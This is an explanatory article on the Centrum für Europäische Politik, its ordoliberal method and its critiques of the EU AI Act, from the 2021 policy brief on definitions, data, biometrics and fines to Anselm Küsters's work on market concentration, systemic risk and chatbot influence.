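# The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) and its critique of the EU AI Act

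## The cep, its analysts and the standard by which it judges laws

The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep), or the Centre for European Policy, is a German think tank that assesses the economic and legal consequences of EU legislation. It began in Freiburg and works in the tradition of ordoliberalism, the Freiburg school's view that the state should set and enforce general rules that keep markets competitive, but not steer their outcomes. Since 2021 its analysts have applied that view to the AI Act, the EU law that regulates artificial intelligence systems and models according to their risk. They have asked for lighter rules in some places and stricter ones in others.

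### Foundation, money and offices

cep dates from 2006, according to On Think Tanks' *Centrum für Europäische Politik*, an entry in a directory of policy institutes. It belongs to a charitable foundation, the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik, which the regional authority in Stuttgart recognised as a legal entity on 22 June 2005. *Ordnungspolitik* is the German term for policy on the framework of rules within which an economy runs. The foundation's stated purpose, in Stiftung Ordnungspolitik's *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*, its annual report, is to promote research and education that strengthen a free economic and social order.

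The foundation took in €1.66 million in 2025, including €1.47 million in donations and grants. It spent €1.45 million, about four-fifths of it on staff. cep describes itself as free of vested interests and party-political influence, but readers cannot check this from the accounts alone because the foundation's income statement lists donations as a single sum.

cep has offices in Freiburg and Berlin and partner institutes in Paris (the Centre de Politique Européenne) and Rome (the Centro Politiche Europee). It added a Helsinki hub, cep Nordic Countries, in early August 2026, according to its *Publications Archive*. The hub works on digitalisation, AI and economic security. cep also wants it to promote ordoliberalism and the social market economy in Scandinavia and the Baltic states.

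The cep is separate from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, though readers often confuse the two. Their names differ by one word, and CEPS also has researchers on regulation and the digital economy. Karel Lannoo has been chief executive of CEPS since 2000, and the CEPS *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers its own board, finances and membership programme.

### Leadership and analysts

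The economist Henning Vöpel has directed cep since October 2021 and was still listed by cep as chief executive and board in July 2026. He wrote his doctorate on the stabilising effects of monetary policy and ran the Hamburg Institute of International Economics from 2014 to 2021. Lüder Gerken was still president in 2020, according to a brochure by cep (2020). He had led Freiburg's Walter Eucken Institut, named after the school's founder, from 1991 to 2001. By 2024, according to cep's *Board of Foundation*, he chaired the foundation board, which ensures that the institute's work and spending serve the foundation's purpose. The trustees in 2020 included Leszek Balcerowicz, who designed Poland's market reforms after communism, and Günther Oettinger, a former European commissioner.

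Matthias Kullas heads cep's division for the internal market, competition, and economic and fiscal policy. A cep staff profile that gives no name but matches his post and publications lists an earlier job as a researcher at the University of Würzburg, at Norbert Berthold's chair for economic order and social policy. The publications it lists cover sovereign default, the euro, copyright and online platforms, and include the 2021 brief on the AI Act. AI was one of many internal-market subjects for Kullas, who worked on the AI Act proposal with Lukas Harta, another cep analyst.

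Anselm Küsters, cep's main writer on AI, is also a historian of ordoliberalism, the doctrine that cep applies. He studied history, German literature and economics at Heidelberg, economic and social history at Oxford and European law at Würzburg, and took his doctorate at Frankfurt. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory's *Dr. Anselm Küsters* summarises his doctoral thesis, in which he used computer-aided text analysis to search European Commission decisions and court rulings on competition for ordoliberal ideas. Earlier work had concentrated on whether ordoliberals shaped the founding of EU competition law, while Küsters examined how far their concepts mattered in its later practice. For his Oxford thesis he applied a similar method to the annual reports of Germany's Council of Economic Experts from 1964 to 2017. He concluded that ordoliberal thought was not always present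 in them, but that particular ideas came back during domestic crises. He is not uncritical of the doctrine, and in the title of a talk he gave in Tübingen in November 2025 he asked whether anybody still needs ordoliberalism.

Küsters kept the digital department when he took on the Nordic hub. At the end of July 2026 cep gave him both titles, Scientific Director of cep Nordic Countries and Head of Division Digitalisation and AI, and in September it quoted him under the first. According to cep's *Digitalisation & New Technologies*, the department is concerned with how to protect fair competition and human dignity in the digital age. The inclusion of dignity, which is not an economic category, helps explain why some of Küsters's proposals go beyond a plain case for deregulation.

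### Ordoliberalism as a test for laws

The Freiburg school formed around the economist Walter Eucken and the jurist Franz Böhm. The University of Freiburg (2019) also associates Friedrich August von Hayek with the school, and describes the tradition as a plea for framing market processes indirectly, through rules. Stiftung Ordnungspolitik asks of every economic measure whether the state wants to influence only the conditions under which markets work, or to bring about particular results by intervening at its own discretion. The foundation prefers the first kind of measure, in which the state sets the rules, people act freely within them, and nobody can predict the exact results.

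Ordoliberalism differs from laissez-faire, whose adherents want the state to keep out of markets as far as possible. Ordoliberals hold that markets left alone can end in cartels and monopolies, and that such private power threatens freedom much as state power does. They therefore want a state strong enough to police competition. Industrial policy goes beyond this role, because the government decides which sectors, technologies or firms should grow and then subsidises or protects them. An ordoliberal would support a general ban on price-fixing cartels, which binds every firm without deciding which ones succeed, but would reject a law that reserved subsidies for one national champion.

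The foundation accepts direct intervention only if the market fails to reach an efficient result by itself and the intervention raises efficiency, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to intervene. By efficiency it means economic efficiency, which takes into account what quantities are worth. Technical efficiency compares only the physical quantities, such as the electricity a machine uses for each unit it makes. A rule that forced every factory to buy the machines that use the least electricity would improve technical efficiency, but it could waste money if the machines cost more than the power they saved.

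This is awkward for a law like the AI Act, which aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights as well as to serve the internal market. An efficiency test has little to offer on how much discrimination by a hiring program is too much. Here the second half of the foundation's method has more to contribute. It consists of three questions from the EU treaties:

- **Competence.** Do the treaties give the EU the power to pass this measure, and by which procedure?
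- **Subsidiarity.** Could the member states achieve the aim well enough themselves?
- **Proportionality.** Is the measure suitable and necessary for its aim, and is its burden reasonable in relation to that aim?

Legal objections alone can decide cep's verdict on a proposal. In 2025 its analysts examined the planned "28th regime", an EU-wide company form that founders could choose in place of the 27 national ones. They broadly welcomed the internal market strategy it belonged to, but argued that a new supranational company form does not harmonise national laws, so the EU cannot base it on its internal market powers and needs a unanimous vote of the governments. cep also approaches subsidiarity sceptically, because it holds that EU lawmakers often check the principle only as a formality and so often breach it.

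cep's economic test does not always favour the lighter rule. When the Commission proposed in 2025 to limit sustainability reporting to firms with more than 1,000 employees, cep welcomed the relief for smaller firms but called the threshold arbitrary and a distortion of the market. It preferred common standards that were graded proportionately. That same year, it judged common EU rules for space activities necessary to give competitors equal conditions, but warned that complex permits and reports could overwhelm small firms. On quantum technology, it warned against too much state direction and recommended competitive mechanisms.

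cep's proposals for digital taxes raise the question of how strictly it applies its own doctrine. After the United States announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, cep's analysts proposed a levy on imported system software, a tax on the revenue that digital services draw from their users' contributions, and a charge for network access. One aim was to strengthen the EU's negotiating position. Taxes with that aim are hard to describe as a neutral framework, and cep itself called them an addition to the EU's defensive instruments rather than a long-term ideal. The analysts justified them partly by the entrenched market power of a few corporations. That is a good ordoliberal reason to act, but ordoliberals can disagree about which instrument to use.

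### From the test to a published verdict

cep condenses its judgement of a proposal into a traffic light, which it regards as its trademark. Three colours stand for five grades, which cep's *Our traffic lights system* sets out in words. From best to worst, they are:

1. Lawmakers can adopt the measure as it stands.
2. They can adopt it with the changes that cep describes.
3. They must revise it, and can adopt it only with those changes.
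4. The measure is very questionable, and they should adopt it, if at all, only with those changes.
5. They should not adopt it in any case.

Three of the five grades depend on "the described changes", so a reader learns rather little from the colour alone. Two proposals with the same colour may need quite different changes.

The format of a cep publication indicates its purpose. A cepPolicyBrief (cepAnalyse in German) concisely reviews a single Commission document. A cepAdhoc comments briefly on a current issue, a cepInput offers ideas on a wider policy problem, and a cepStudy examines a subject at length. The 2021 legal analysis of the AI Act is a policy brief. Küsters's best-known work on AI mostly appeared in the freer formats, including what cep lists as an Adhoc of December 2022 on AI as a systemic risk and an Input of March 2024 on competition in generative AI.

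cep aims to evaluate EU proposals while lawmakers can still change them. Its December 2021 brief therefore assessed a Commission draft that Parliament and the member states then rewrote over more than two years. An objection that was sound in 2021 may not apply to the adopted law.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk of their use. *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide for companies by the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK), gives examples of each. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and using the ratings against them elsewhere. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Chatbots and similar systems must meet transparency requirements, chiefly to tell people that they are dealing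 with a machine. Spam filters, AI in video games and most other software face no additional requirements.

Most of the dispute with cep concerns the high-risk tier. A system is high-risk if it forms part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a machine or a medical device (Annex I of the Act), or if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, education, credit or critical infrastructure (Annex III). DIHK gives the example of software that extracts data from job applicants' CVs and filters them. The software's provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, in which either the provider or an independent body checks the system against the Act's requirements. The employer who uses the software also has duties,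 including keeping logs and informing applicants.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit badly into tiers based on use because one model can have thousands of uses. The Act therefore gives their providers separate duties. All providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from such models. A Code of Practice, drafted with outside experts, describes how providers can meet these duties.

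National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for most other breaches by companies, including model providers, can reach €15 million or 3%.

The original timetable spread the duties over three years; the amendments of 2026 have since changed the dates for high-risk systems.

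| Date in the 2024 text | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for Annex III high-risk systems; Commission enforcement against model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for Annex I high-risk systems; duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

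The law thus bound providers of new general-purpose models for a year before the Commission could punish a breach. That year ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order its provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines.

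## Technology neutrality, legal certainty and proportionality in the 2021 analysis

The Commission published its draft of the AI Act, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. cep assessed it favourably that December in cepAnalyse 27/2021. An English summary, *European Artificial Intelligence Act (cepPolicyBrief COM2021 206)* (Kullas and Harta, 2021), called the proposals "largely positive" and historically unique by global comparison. But the full analysis, *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Harta and Kullas, 2021), began its economic assessment by objecting to a law about AI as such.

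### From the White Paper to the draft law

cep had already taken up the question twice in 2020. When a draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI leaked that January, Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, compared the options in it. They liked the idea of amending existing product-safety and liability law, because this would close the known gaps without any AI-specific act. Binding rules for high-risk applications had the merit of covering private firms too. But if the law left "high-risk" vague, they warned, companies would play down the risks of their products to escape the rules.

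In *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, cep's Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) judged the Commission's choice of binding rules for high-risk applications appropriate on the whole. They argued that strict rules could hurt European start-ups, which would bear the costs from their first day, while American rivals could grow first and comply only on entering the EU market. Confining the rules to high-risk uses would, in their view, limit that damage. Their main complaint was still the definition of high-risk, since the Commission's White Paper seemed to include any use with a "legal effect" in a listed sector, however slight the effect.

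The 2021 draft replaced this abstract test with a list of specific uses in eight areas, alongside products that already needed third-party safety checks. Harta and Kullas approved, arguing that high-risk systems were more dangerous and deserved stricter rules, and that a closed list kept costs down for everyone else. A list makes clear which uses count as high-risk, but it may not include the right ones. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, later commissioned a study by the law professor Martin Ebers. According to its *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), he found that the Act's classification lacked adequate empirical support.

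Harta and Kullas also welcomed the draft's reach beyond the EU. Foreign providers would face the same rules as European ones, and nobody could escape them by running a system abroad and using its results in Europe. cep checks every proposal against the EU treaties, and here they found no problem with subsidiarity, although the institute often finds breaches of it. They also endorsed the draft's two legal bases, the EU's internal market power for most of the law and its data protection power for the rules on police use of biometric identification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act as adopted, kept both.

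### The case for technology neutrality

Harta and Kullas argued that regulation should be neutral between technologies, but that the draft subjected AI systems to duties that did not apply to other technologies, especially established ones. They concluded that the Commission should have aimed its rules at the goals it wanted to reach instead of at AI systems.

cep used social scoring as its example and saw no reason for the law to ban it only when an AI system does the scoring. Suppose one city rates its residents' trustworthiness with a machine-learning model, and another has clerks add up points from a printed table. Residents with low scores lose the same benefits in both cities, but only the first city breaks the law. The rule also favours the second city's method for reasons unrelated to its quality, which is the kind of distortion ordoliberals object to.

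cep instead proposed banning machines from making decisions that significantly affect the rights of a person or company if no human can correct those decisions, for instance because the machine's logic is too complex for a human to check. This technology-neutral rule could be stricter than the Commission's draft. The draft would let a bank use a very complex credit model that met the high-risk requirements, but under cep's rule the bank could not let that model refuse loans unless its staff could correct a wrong refusal.

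The first premise is largely factual, and it is true where no other law already covers the harm. EU law has some technology-neutral rules of this type. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, whatever software produces them. cep's rule would have gone further by also protecting companies.

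The second premise is more open to dispute. Lawmakers write special rules for cars and medicines because these pose dangers that general duties of care handle badly. Whether AI belongs in that group depends on its distinctive characteristics. In the memorandum to its proposal, which EU Monitor's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) reproduces, the Commission named opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour as characteristics of AI that can harm fundamental rights.

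### Opacity and learning in use

Opacity matters because somebody still has to prove that a technology-neutral rule was breached. A ban on discrimination in hiring covers both humans and software. But in an example from Gasparotti and Harta's cep paper of February 2020, a program interviews job applicants, and if nobody can reconstruct why it rejected one of them, she may never be able to show that it discriminated. Ruschemeier and Bareis (2025), in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, made a related argument about power, that people cannot understand or explain how a system reaches an output that decides about them. They accepted that existing law already applies to AI, but thought the GDPR was reaching its limits with generative AI and predictive analytics because it regulates single acts of processing data about identifiable people.

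AI is also unusual in that some systems keep changing after sale, whereas product-safety law traditionally checks a product when it reaches the market. Gasparotti and Harta described a fitness watch trained on balanced data that then collects new data mostly from active, healthy wearers. Over time it may recommend workouts that are too hard for old or unfit people, even though it was safe when it went on sale.

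Harta and Kullas conceded much of this in the same analysis. They wrote that even providers often do not know the logical inferences their systems make, and they asked for stricter rules for systems that keep learning. They wanted to limit the definition of AI to systems that learn and decide autonomously, which would have made the law more specific to one technology. They also accepted the Commission's power to add techniques and high-risk uses to the law's lists, partly because AI was developing too fast for the ordinary legislative procedure. In the short version, Kullas and Harta (2021) called forward-looking regulation of AI very important for Europe's digital sovereignty.

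cep could reply that a law can refer to opacity and continued learning without mentioning AI. Its alternative rule does roughly that, since it applies to any machine whose decisions humans cannot correct. The remaining disagreement is whether "AI system" is a good enough stand-in for those properties. It often is for duties about testing, records and human oversight, but not for social scoring, because the harm to the person scored does not depend on how the score was calculated. The neutrality argument is therefore strongest against the bans and much weaker against the high-risk tier, which cep supported.

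Lawmakers did not accept cep's argument for technology neutrality on either social scoring or uncorrectable decisions. The adopted Article 5 still bans social scoring only where an AI system is involved. Two provisions come closest to cep's proposed rule on uncorrectable decisions, but both apply only to AI systems classified as high-risk. Article 14, like the draft, requires that human overseers be able to override or reverse an output, and Article 86 adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by certain decisions.

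### Definitions and duties that firms could not apply

Harta and Kullas's objections about legal certainty began with the draft's definition of AI. It covered software that pursued human-defined objectives, produced outputs such as predictions or decisions, and used at least one listed technique. These techniques included machine learning, but also logic-based methods, statistical approaches, and search and optimisation. Harta and Kullas objected that the definition covered many programs that had been in use for years and were not "intelligent". A plausible example is a benefits calculator that applies rules typed in by civil servants.

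The adopted law moved part of the way towards cep's position. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, drops the list of techniques and depends on whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, so the benefits calculator would probably fall outside the Act. But cep had wanted autonomous learning to count for more. Under the definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but need not, so the Act also covers systems that stop learning before they go on sale. The recital also keeps some logic-based systems within the Act's scope.

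The draft also banned AI that used "subliminal" techniques to influence people in ways that could cause physical or psychological harm. Harta and Kullas pointed out that the draft defined neither the techniques nor the harm. They thought the ban as worded might cover any AI-assisted advertisement that led someone to do something they later regretted.

The adopted Article 5 also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, but its conditions are tighter. To be banned, a system must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Recital 29 states that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, which answers cep's example almost directly. The Act still does not define "subliminal". The Commission explained the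 term in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, but these are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. Enforcement had not clarified much either, since no authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Their most convincing objection concerned data. The draft required providers to develop high-risk systems with data sets that were representative, free of errors and complete. Harta and Kullas replied that nobody could guarantee this. If a company trains a system on its own staff records, the data will never be complete, because the company keeps hiring. The adopted law, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, is less strict. It requires data to be representative enough for the system's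 intended purpose and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, so an employer that trains a system on this year's records does not breach the law merely because someone new joins.

Some other duties were vague. Providers had to make systems accurate, robust and transparent enough for users to interpret the results, and Harta and Kullas wanted technical standards to specify how. The adopted Act relies on such standards, but they came late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites their delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Almost five years after cep raised the point, many providers still had no agreed technical standards to follow.

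### Where cep wanted stricter rules

The draft let most providers of high-risk systems in the listed areas carry out their own conformity assessments. Harta and Kullas called this misguided and wanted independent third parties to assess every high-risk system, to reduce the danger of superficial checks. Their position fits the earlier worry that firms would understate their risks. Lawmakers did not adopt the proposal. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the 2024 text has providers in seven of the eight listed areas, including hiring, education and credit, assess their own systems. In the eighth, biometrics, providers need an independent body if they have not fully applied the relevant standards or if no such standards exist. The Commission may extend independent checks to the other areas, but it must consider whether enough qualified bodies exist. The practical objections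 to cep's demand are that there may be too few of these bodies and that the checks would add costs for the small firms cep wanted to spare elsewhere.

Harta and Kullas thought it unnecessary to identify risks over the whole life of a system that no longer changes after sale. They wanted stricter rules for systems that continue to learn. The Act barely distinguishes between the two. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The draft already contained this exemption. A hiring tool can therefore retrain itself every month without a new assessment if the provider described the process in advance.

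The draft restricted police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, for example through cameras. Harta and Kullas argued that it makes no essential difference to people whether they are identified immediately or 24 hours later. They wanted the rules to depend on the duration of the surveillance and the reason for it, and to forbid continuous or prolonged use without a link to a specific past event, such as a crime caught on video.

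The adopted law moved considerably closer to cep's position on delayed identification. Article 26 forbids the police to use it in an untargeted way with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a missing person, according to the marked-up Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). To search for a suspect or convicted person, the police need approval from a court or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts. The Act still limits real-time identification more tightly, so it keeps the distinction that cep criticised.

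Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems use bodily features to infer people's feelings or to sort them by age, ethnic origin, or sexual or political orientation. The draft Act mostly just required users to tell the people concerned that they were using such a system. cep considered this far too little for such a serious intrusion into private life. Harta and Kullas wanted these systems allowed only for a closed list of purposes, and only if they proved reliable. They doubted that anyone could reliably infer a person's politics or sexuality from outward features.

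Lawmakers tightened the rules by listing prohibited uses, the opposite of cep's approach. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans biometric categorisation that infers traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. Other emotion recognition is high-risk but legal, so a shop may scan its customers' faces for signs of boredom if the system meets the high-risk requirements. Under cep's approach, it could do so only if lawmakers had listed that purpose as permitted.

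The draft AI Act banned social scoring only by public authorities. Harta and Kullas wanted rules for private firms too, because social media and cloud companies can also collect enough personal data to score people. The English summary presented this as a call for a ban, but the full analysis would have let firms score people who had been told openly, outside the small print, and had validly consented, provided that nobody else could access the results. The adopted Act bans scoring by public and private bodies if it leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. In those cases it is stricter than cep's proposal, because it has no exception for consent.

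### Supervision and fines

cep's objections on proportionality concerned the powers of authorities more than the high-risk duties. Harta and Kullas wanted supervisors to see source code, usually a vital trade secret, only as a last resort. Article 74 of the adopted Act comes close to this, since authorities must first have exhausted tests and checks based on data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The analysis also called for a stronger European AI Board, the body in which national authorities cooperate, so that it could act on its own initiative and counterbalance the Commission. The draft had the Commission chair it. In the adopted Act a member state's representative does, and the Board can issue recommendations unprompted. National authorities do not have to explain why they depart from them, as cep had proposed.

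Harta and Kullas accepted that fines must deter large corporations, but saw no reason for them to exceed those in other EU laws. The draft's highest ceiling was €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, compared with €20 million or 4% under the GDPR. Because courts had yet to interpret many of the draft's terms, Harta and Kullas feared that the threat of such fines would mainly keep small companies from developing AI.

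For example, a company with a turnover of €10 million faced a ceiling of €30 million, three times its annual turnover, because the higher limit applied and 6% of its turnover was only €600,000. The percentage mattered only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, where 6% exceeds €30 million. The adopted Article 99 reverses the rule for SMEs, which face whichever limit is lower. If the example company has fewer than 250 staff and counts as an SME, its ceilings changed as follows.

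| Breach | 2021 draft | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €30 million | €700,000 (7%) |
| High-risk system developed with inadequate data | €30 million | €300,000 (3%) |
| Most other breaches | €20 million | €300,000 (3%) |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million | €100,000 (1%) |

These fines are maximums, and even the draft required member states to consider the economic viability of small providers. Still, the maximum fell by a factor of about 43 for a banned practice and by a factor of 100 for inadequate data, which addresses most of cep's concern about small firms.

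The top rate rose for large companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faced a fine of up to €600 million for a banned practice under the draft, and faces up to €700 million under the Act. The maximum under the GDPR is €400 million. For most other breaches, the company's maximum fine fell from €400 million in the draft to €300 million in the Act. In 2026 lawmakers extended the lower-limit rule to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME category, but not for banned practices.

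## Market power as a source of AI risk

cep's 2021 analysis took AI systems one at a time and asked what each could do to the people it affected. Anselm Küsters has since added a danger that comes from the market. If a few companies supply the models that everybody uses, their mistakes and their haste affect everybody. For him, competition policy is therefore part of AI safety. He reached this view over several papers, and the earliest was mainly about crises.

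### Two meanings of systemic risk

Küsters (2022) warned in *AI as Systemic Risk in a Polycrisis* about software that learns from calm periods and then fails in a crisis. A polycrisis is a set of crises that reinforce one another. When the pandemic began, many people suddenly shopped only online, and AI tools for detecting credit card fraud blocked many legitimate payments. Such a shock can mislead every tool trained on data from the same period at once, which is more serious than an error at one bank.

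Küsters doubted that a law could sort systems by risk in advance, because nobody knows how a system will behave once circumstances change. If lawmakers kept that approach, he wanted them to classify more systems as crisis-sensitive and therefore high-risk. He also wanted well-staffed authorities to carry out regular audits without overburdening start-ups. These proposals would have made the law stricter, whereas a year earlier his colleagues Harta and Kullas had praised the short list of high-risk uses for keeping costs down.

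The adopted AI Act instead ties "systemic risk" to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). If every European bank used the same small fraud detector, one fault could stop payments across the continent. For Küsters this would be a prime example of systemic risk, but it falls outside the Act's definition because the detector is not a general-purpose model.

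His usage is closer to that of financial regulators, who worry about failures that spread from one institution to others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) also draws on finance, as well as on complex systems theory and cybersecurity. The Act's meaning is broad. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 papers that follows the Act's definition, lists 13 categories of risk, including environmental harm and loss of control.

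### Why a few firms might race

Market structure became central to cep's argument in January 2024. In *Weniger KI-Risiken durch mehr Wettbewerb* ("less AI risk through more competition"), Küsters and Vöpel (2024) observed that training a large model costs a lot, while serving one more user costs little. Big providers therefore have lower costs per user. Newcomers also struggle to get chips, data and skilled staff. The likely result is an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers.

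Firms in such a market, they argued, focus less on users than on winning a prize they may get to keep. This leads to a "rat race" in which competitors spend more than they can gain and outsiders bear part of the damage. They cited Microsoft, which put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine early and then struggled with errors, and Google, which rushed out its chatbot Bard. Bard made a factual mistake in its first public demonstration, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The Google case also counts against their argument, since a loss of that size gives a firm good reason to check its next product more carefully.

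Küsters and Vöpel then made a bolder claim, that existential risk (the risk that AI destroys or subjugates humanity) is highest in an oligopoly and lower both under a monopoly and among many small competitors. They compared this to the inverted U that Aghion and colleagues (2005) found for innovation, which peaks at a moderate level of competition. They offered only this comparison as support, with no model or data on risk.

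The analogy weakens their case for competition. If risk rises and falls with innovation, a market of many small firms should be safer but less inventive, yet they expected more open markets to improve both safety and innovation. And if a monopoly is also fairly safe, safety alone gives no reason to prefer competition. Their case against monopoly must then rest on other grounds, chiefly consumer choice and the political power of large firms.

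Küsters and Vöpel also argued that extra competition would make firms more careful instead of faster because of their customers. Careful providers want to stand out from careless ones, for instance by publishing audits, and their carefulness gives them an advantage if customers can choose between providers and understand the difference. Küsters and Vöpel acknowledged that customers often lack the knowledge to judge something as abstract as AI.

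Even well-informed customers would pay only to avoid harm to themselves. A retailer buying a customer-service model will pay extra for fewer wrong answers, but it gains almost nothing if the model also refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Competition for customers therefore does little about the worst dangers, which fall on third parties. Besides competition, Küsters and Vöpel wanted the EU to put the AI Act into force quickly, with outside audits, clearer liability and better treatment for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

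### Influence over buyers and voters

By July 2025, Küsters was writing more about influence than about accidents. *The Algorithmic Hand* (Küsters, 2025) starts from a US survey in which 27% of respondents used AI tools instead of search engines. A search engine offers a page of links, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer, so its provider selects the sources, ranks them and words the result out of the user's sight.

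He described three ways in which such answers become slanted:

- **Training data.** Text from the web over-represents English-language sources and Western views.
- **Filters.** The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave a nuanced answer on Taiwan's statehood when it ran on a laptop, a vaguer one in DeepSeek's own app, and an evasive one through another company's service.
- **Wording.** Buyl and colleagues found that the same questions in English and Chinese drew different moral judgements of people such as Edward Snowden.

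There is good evidence that slanted text can sway people. In experiments with 2,582 participants, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' attitudes, and warnings about the bias did not help. In another study that Küsters cites, by Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who were paid for succeeding, and it could lead people to both right and wrong answers.

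Küsters used this to build a "theory of harm", the explanation a competition authority needs of how a company's conduct does damage. A leading chatbot provider may combine a dominant position, detailed knowledge of each user and the power to favour certain values. Authorities that look only at prices and market shares would miss this combination. He found a precedent in the 2022 Google Android judgment, in which the EU's General Court linked access to several information sources with "plurality in a democratic society". In 2025 the Dutch competition authority imposed conditions to protect media pluralism when DPG Media took over the broadcaster RTL Nederland. Küsters conceded that such decisions raise doubts about legal certainty and about whether competition officials have the expertise to make them.

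These experiments show that models can influence people, but not that concentration makes the influence worse. Concentration matters because one slant that reaches most voters does more damage than ten that partly cancel out. More providers would help most with slant from filters, which differ from company to company, and less with slant from training data if they all used the same web pages. Competition can even reward manipulation. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that without strong privacy laws, more competition in AI worsens surveillance, manipulation and disinformation.

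Küsters also criticised the AI Act's computing threshold as too narrow, because a model below it can still shape what people see. However, the Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, including its number of business users. Küsters has a stronger case that the Act does not explicitly address how models influence preferences through the order and presentation of information.

Küsters's most unusual remedy is "utility engineering", in which researchers put thousands of dilemmas to a model to find out its preferences and then adjust them. He suggested that citizens chosen by lot could decide what those preferences should be, and compared this to a tax that corrects a market failure without dictating individual choices. But prescribing a model's values is a large step for an ordoliberal, because the company could not carry on as before, as it can after paying a tax.

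### How concentrated the market is

In *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Küsters and Kullas expected a "winner-takes-most" market for models. They reviewed their forecasts in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (2026) and corrected this prediction.

| Part of the market | Concern in March 2024 | Assessment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No immediate problem | Slightly worse, as AI companies sign more exclusive deals with publishers |
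| Computing power | The most serious bottleneck | Still the most serious; Nvidia has 80–92% of the AI chip market and three cloud companies have 63% of theirs |
| Models | One or a few winners | Much better, with several strong rivals and good open models |
| Services for users | Early warning signs | Worse, as chatbots become shops and platforms for other companies' apps |

The claim that a few model providers dominate was thus weaker by 2026 than when Küsters and Vöpel relied on it. In *More competition in the AI sector*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers and Bourreau go further and describe competition in AI as currently strong.

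Küsters and Kullas remained worried partly because users may not switch even when they have good alternatives. They cited Nagle and Yue, who studied OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many models. Closed models had 80% of the usage there, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world market, so its users may not be typical.

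Their other reason was that rivalry between models depends on access to chips, data centres and electricity, which only the largest companies can secure at the scale that future models will need. They gave this reason in answer to the Hayekian objection that authorities should leave such a fast-moving market alone. It is a sound argument for competition policy, but it weakens the link between market power and safety, because Nvidia does not decide how thoroughly OpenAI tests a model, and scarce chips may even slow a race between developers.

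They wanted monthly market assessments and faster merger reviews for AI partnerships. They also suggested amending the AI Act so that providers of models with systemic risk undergo an annual check of market concentration. Serious findings would automatically allow the Commission's competition department to open an inquiry into the sector. The annual check would be the kind of duty Kullas had objected to in 2021, because it would apply only to AI.

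### Would more competitors be safer?

The main objection to Küsters is that more competitors may race harder. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, examines how competition affects when firms release AI that may be unsafe, comparing competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit, as a monopoly or cartel would. Competitors may release too early if being first brings an advantage, or wait too long if they can learn from a rival's experience.

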